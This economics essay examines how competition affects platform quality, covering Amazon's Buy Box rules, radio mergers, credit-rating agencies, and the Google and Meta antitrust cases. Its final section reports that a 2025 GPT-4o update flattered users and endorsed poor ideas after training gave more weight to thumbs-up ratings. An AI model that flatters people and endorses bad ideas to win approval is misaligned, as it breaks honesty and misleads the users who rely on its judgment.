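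Estimates of how much Amazon favours its own products depend heavily on what researchers compare. *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) examined more than 8 million search results from 22 national Amazon sites and found that Amazon's products had an average advantage of 24 places, but it could account for only basic differences between products. *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) reports that the advantage shrank after the European Union designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that brings special obligations. It also reports that Jürgensmeier and Skiera found little favouritism in three countries when they measured a product's visibility across the whole site instead of its place in particular searches.

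### A British rule about recommendations

Amazon agreed with the UK competition authority to stop favouring offers that qualify for Prime, its fast-delivery subscription, when it chooses the offer shown in the Buy Box. Sellers often qualify by paying Amazon to store and deliver their goods, so this preference could have steered shoppers towards offers that earned Amazon more. The change took effect in May 2024.

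In *Platform Recommendation Algorithms, Niche Market Entry, and Quality Competition*, Cai, Han and Gu (2025) compared popular products on Amazon's British and American sites for 40 days before and after the change. The table shows how the British products changed relative to the American ones.

| Outcome | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Clicks on the product | +0.9% |
| Price of the featured offer | −0.3% |
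| Featured offers delivered within five days | −1.4 percentage points |
| Time to restock the featured offer | +2.3% |
| Number of sellers' offers per product | −0.5% |
| Sales rank | 2.6% worse |

Shoppers got slightly lower prices and slightly worse service. Sellers who had ranked low before the change cut their prices by about 1 per cent, while those near the top barely changed theirs. The new rule therefore increased competition for the Buy Box, but mainly on price, which sellers can change more quickly than delivery.

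Cai and colleagues interpret the worse sales ranks as a fall in purchases, but shoppers may have bought as much as before and chosen less popular items. A sales rank compares a product with others in its category, and the study covered only the most-clicked products. Amazon made other commitments at the same time, including one that let sellers negotiate rates with independent delivery companies, so the algorithm may not explain every change.

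### When radio stations merged

American radio, which is free to listeners and funded by advertisers, offers a longer record of what happens when platforms lose rivals. Congress relaxed limits on station ownership in 1996, and at the peak of the merger wave that followed, more than a fifth of stations changed hands each year.

A merged radio owner has a reason to play more adverts, because some listeners who switch away will move to another of its stations. It also has a reason to play fewer, because scarce advertising time sells for more. Jeziorski (2012), in *Effects of Mergers in Two-sided Markets*, estimated which effect was stronger by modelling the choices of listeners, advertisers and stations from 1996 to 2006.

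He concluded that the mergers cut advertising by 11 per cent and raised its price by 6 per cent. Advertisers' welfare fell by 21 per cent, while listeners' welfare rose by 0.2 per cent. In this market, competition had mainly protected the advertisers, who were the paying customers. Advertisers' losses were largest in towns with fewer than half a million people, where merged owners had more control over prices.

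Merged owners changed some stations' formats, which gave listeners a wider choice and made them 0.3 per cent better off. Jeziorski estimates that the changes in advertising left listeners 0.1 per cent worse off, which is odd because there was less advertising overall.

The result depends on how well the model estimates what would have happened without the mergers. Total advertising rose by about 10 per cent over the decade and people spent about 15 per cent less time listening. Those figures could suggest that merged stations were treating listeners worse, but the economy, the population and the alternatives to radio were changing too. The result may not apply to other media. In a study of newspapers that Jeziorski cites, Fan found that mergers hurt readers as well as advertisers.

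### When a third credit-rating agency grew

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default. Borrowers pay for the ratings, and investors use them for free. Investors want accurate ratings, but borrowers want high ones, because a high rating lowers the interest they pay.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the credit rating business until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to examine how the two older agencies responded.

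Where Fitch had a larger market share, the older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded and worse at predicting default. In one comparison, when Fitch's share was low, firms that Standard & Poor's rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated as safe, compared with 2.2 times when Fitch's share was high.

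One explanation is that competition reduced the agencies' expected future profits, and with them the reason to protect their reputations. Suppose an agency can gain $20 million now by inflating ratings, with a 30 per cent chance that investors find out and it loses all its future profit. If that profit is worth $100 million, the expected loss is $30 million and the agency does better by rating honestly. If a new rival reduces the future profit to $50 million, the expected loss falls to $15 million and the agency does better by inflating its ratings.

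Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had instead grown fastest in industries where default was hard to predict, and found that ordinary accounting figures predicted default no worse where Fitch was strong. The evidence is still in dispute. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the effect of Fitch's growth on the level of ratings and found no relation after accounting for unobserved differences between industries.

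If the original result is right, a third agency competed for the borrowers who paid for ratings, at the expense of the investors who relied on them. Recommenders that earn commissions from sellers have a similar conflict of interest, although users can judge a film or a hotel sooner than investors can judge a ten-year bond.

### Google's freedom to make search worse

Courts can order companies to hand over internal studies that outside researchers never see. One such study was evidence in *United States v. Google*, in which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general web search and in the text adverts that accompany it.

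In 2020 Google studied what would happen if it made its search results significantly worse, and concluded it would not lose search revenue. Mehta compared this with a monopolist's ability to raise prices. He found that Google could change its product without worrying that users would go elsewhere, and that it set the prices of text adverts without considering what rivals charged. This is unusually direct evidence against the third step of the four-step argument, that a company loses money when users leave.

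But Mehta also found that Google had the best search engine in the industry and had continued to improve it. A company may maintain quality for reasons other than competition, such as that people search more often when the results are useful. The ruling therefore establishes that Google had little reason to fear losing users, but not that its results had become worse.

The case depended partly on which services count as Google's rivals. Google argued that it also competes with specialised sites, such as Amazon for products and Expedia for flights. Hu, Gleason and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Market or Markets?* using the browsing records of 926 Americans from late 2020. Google handled 72 per cent of their searches on general search engines. In 24 of the 30 largest subject areas, people began more than half of their search sessions on a Google product, sometimes before moving on to a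 specialised site.

Hu and colleagues conclude that people don't treat the specialised sites as substitutes for Google. The records fit that conclusion, but they only cover what people did while Google worked normally, so they don't show where people would have gone if its results had got worse. Mehta also treated general search as a separate market.

In his September 2025 remedies decision in the US search case, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and he let it continue to pay for default placement. A further ruling in December limited default agreements to one year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February.

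The court also declined to require screens that ask people to choose a search engine. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, such choices produced most of the possible gain for users, while access to Google's data barely changed Bing's share. But the court had to restore competition after illegal conduct and consider future rivals, including AI assistants, that the simulations left out.

### Meta's competition with TikTok and YouTube

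The FTC sued Meta over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, arguing that the deals had protected a monopoly in social networking among friends and family. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta. The FTC had to prove that Meta still held a monopoly at the time of the ruling, whatever power it might have had when it bought the two companies.

Boasberg found that Meta's apps had changed too much for the FTC's market definition to fit. Posts from friends took up only 17 per cent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 per cent of the time they spent on Instagram. They spent much of the rest watching recommended videos, which TikTok and YouTube also offer.

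He also relied on evidence of what people do when an app is unavailable. When Meta's services failed for several hours in 2021, many users turned to TikTok and YouTube. When TikTok briefly shut down in the United States in January 2025, people spent more time on Meta's apps. Aridor's experiment blocked an app only on the participants' own phones, while these interruptions also cut off users' friends. Like the experiment, they are good evidence that the services compete for users' time, but they are not good evidence of how many people would leave if quality declined slightly.

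The FTC argued that Meta had let quality fall by showing more adverts and fewer posts from friends. Boasberg did not accept that this proved monopoly power. People were choosing to spend more time on recommended video, so the shift away from friends' posts could be a response to demand. This reasoning measures welfare by people's choices, which don't show whether they would prefer a platform not to exist. Bursztyn and colleagues asked students that question and found that many used Instagram but would have preferred a world without it. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

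### Company documents and the youth-harm trials

In 2008 Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, wrote in an email that "it is better to buy than compete". The FTC used this and later messages about Instagram to argue that he preferred buying rivals to competing with them. The messages are good evidence of his thinking at the time, but they couldn't establish that Meta still had a monopoly in 2025.

Meta could not buy TikTok, so it invested heavily in building a competitor, Reels, whose short videos now fill much of Instagram. Rivalry changed what users saw, but the growth of Reels doesn't show whether they benefited. Those who enjoy the videos may have gained, while others may have lost time they would rather have spent elsewhere, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model of addictive platforms.

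Emails from the Google case show managers disagreeing about what to maximise. In 2019, when Google was worried about slow growth in searches, head of search Ben Gomes warned colleagues that his team was becoming too involved with advertising. He pointed out that Google could easily increase searches in ways that hurt users, for example by turning off spelling correction. His message shows that managers understood the conflict between engagement and quality, but not that Google actually turned off spelling correction.

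In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The evidence included internal goals for the time people spent on Instagram. Mark Zuckerberg testified that Meta had since moved away from such goals.

Four months earlier, Boasberg had found that Meta faced strong competition from YouTube and TikTok. The two decisions are compatible, because a company can face strong rivals and still design a harmful product. But the jury was not asked whether competition had caused the harm, and a monopolist paid by advertisers would also want people to stay longer. To separate the effect of competition from that of advertising, researchers would need records of the same kind of service with and without a strong rival.

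Lawyers pick the documents that help their case, and managers who expect lawsuits may avoid writing things down. So a document that records a specific decision and the reason for it is more informative than a striking phrase, especially if user data show what happened next.

### A flattering update to ChatGPT

Users can sometimes change a service by complaining, before many of them leave. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed poor ideas. Users posted examples online, and within days OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

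OpenAI explained the mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had given more weight in training to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but people who tried it before the full release seemed to like it, so the company went ahead.

The complaints about ChatGPT were what Hirschman called voice, and they worked much faster than exit usually does. At Pandora, for example, listeners took more than a year to respond fully to extra adverts. OpenAI also learned from the complaints what was wrong, which it would not have learned from a fall in the number of users. The risk of losing users to a rival assistant may have added to the pressure, but OpenAI's account doesn't separate its effect from that of the complaints.

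It helped that the flattery was blatant, because anyone could post an absurd reply. Users who get a slightly worse ranking have nothing similar to post. Complaints can also push a company in the opposite direction. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users asked for the older model back, often because they missed its warmth, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers.
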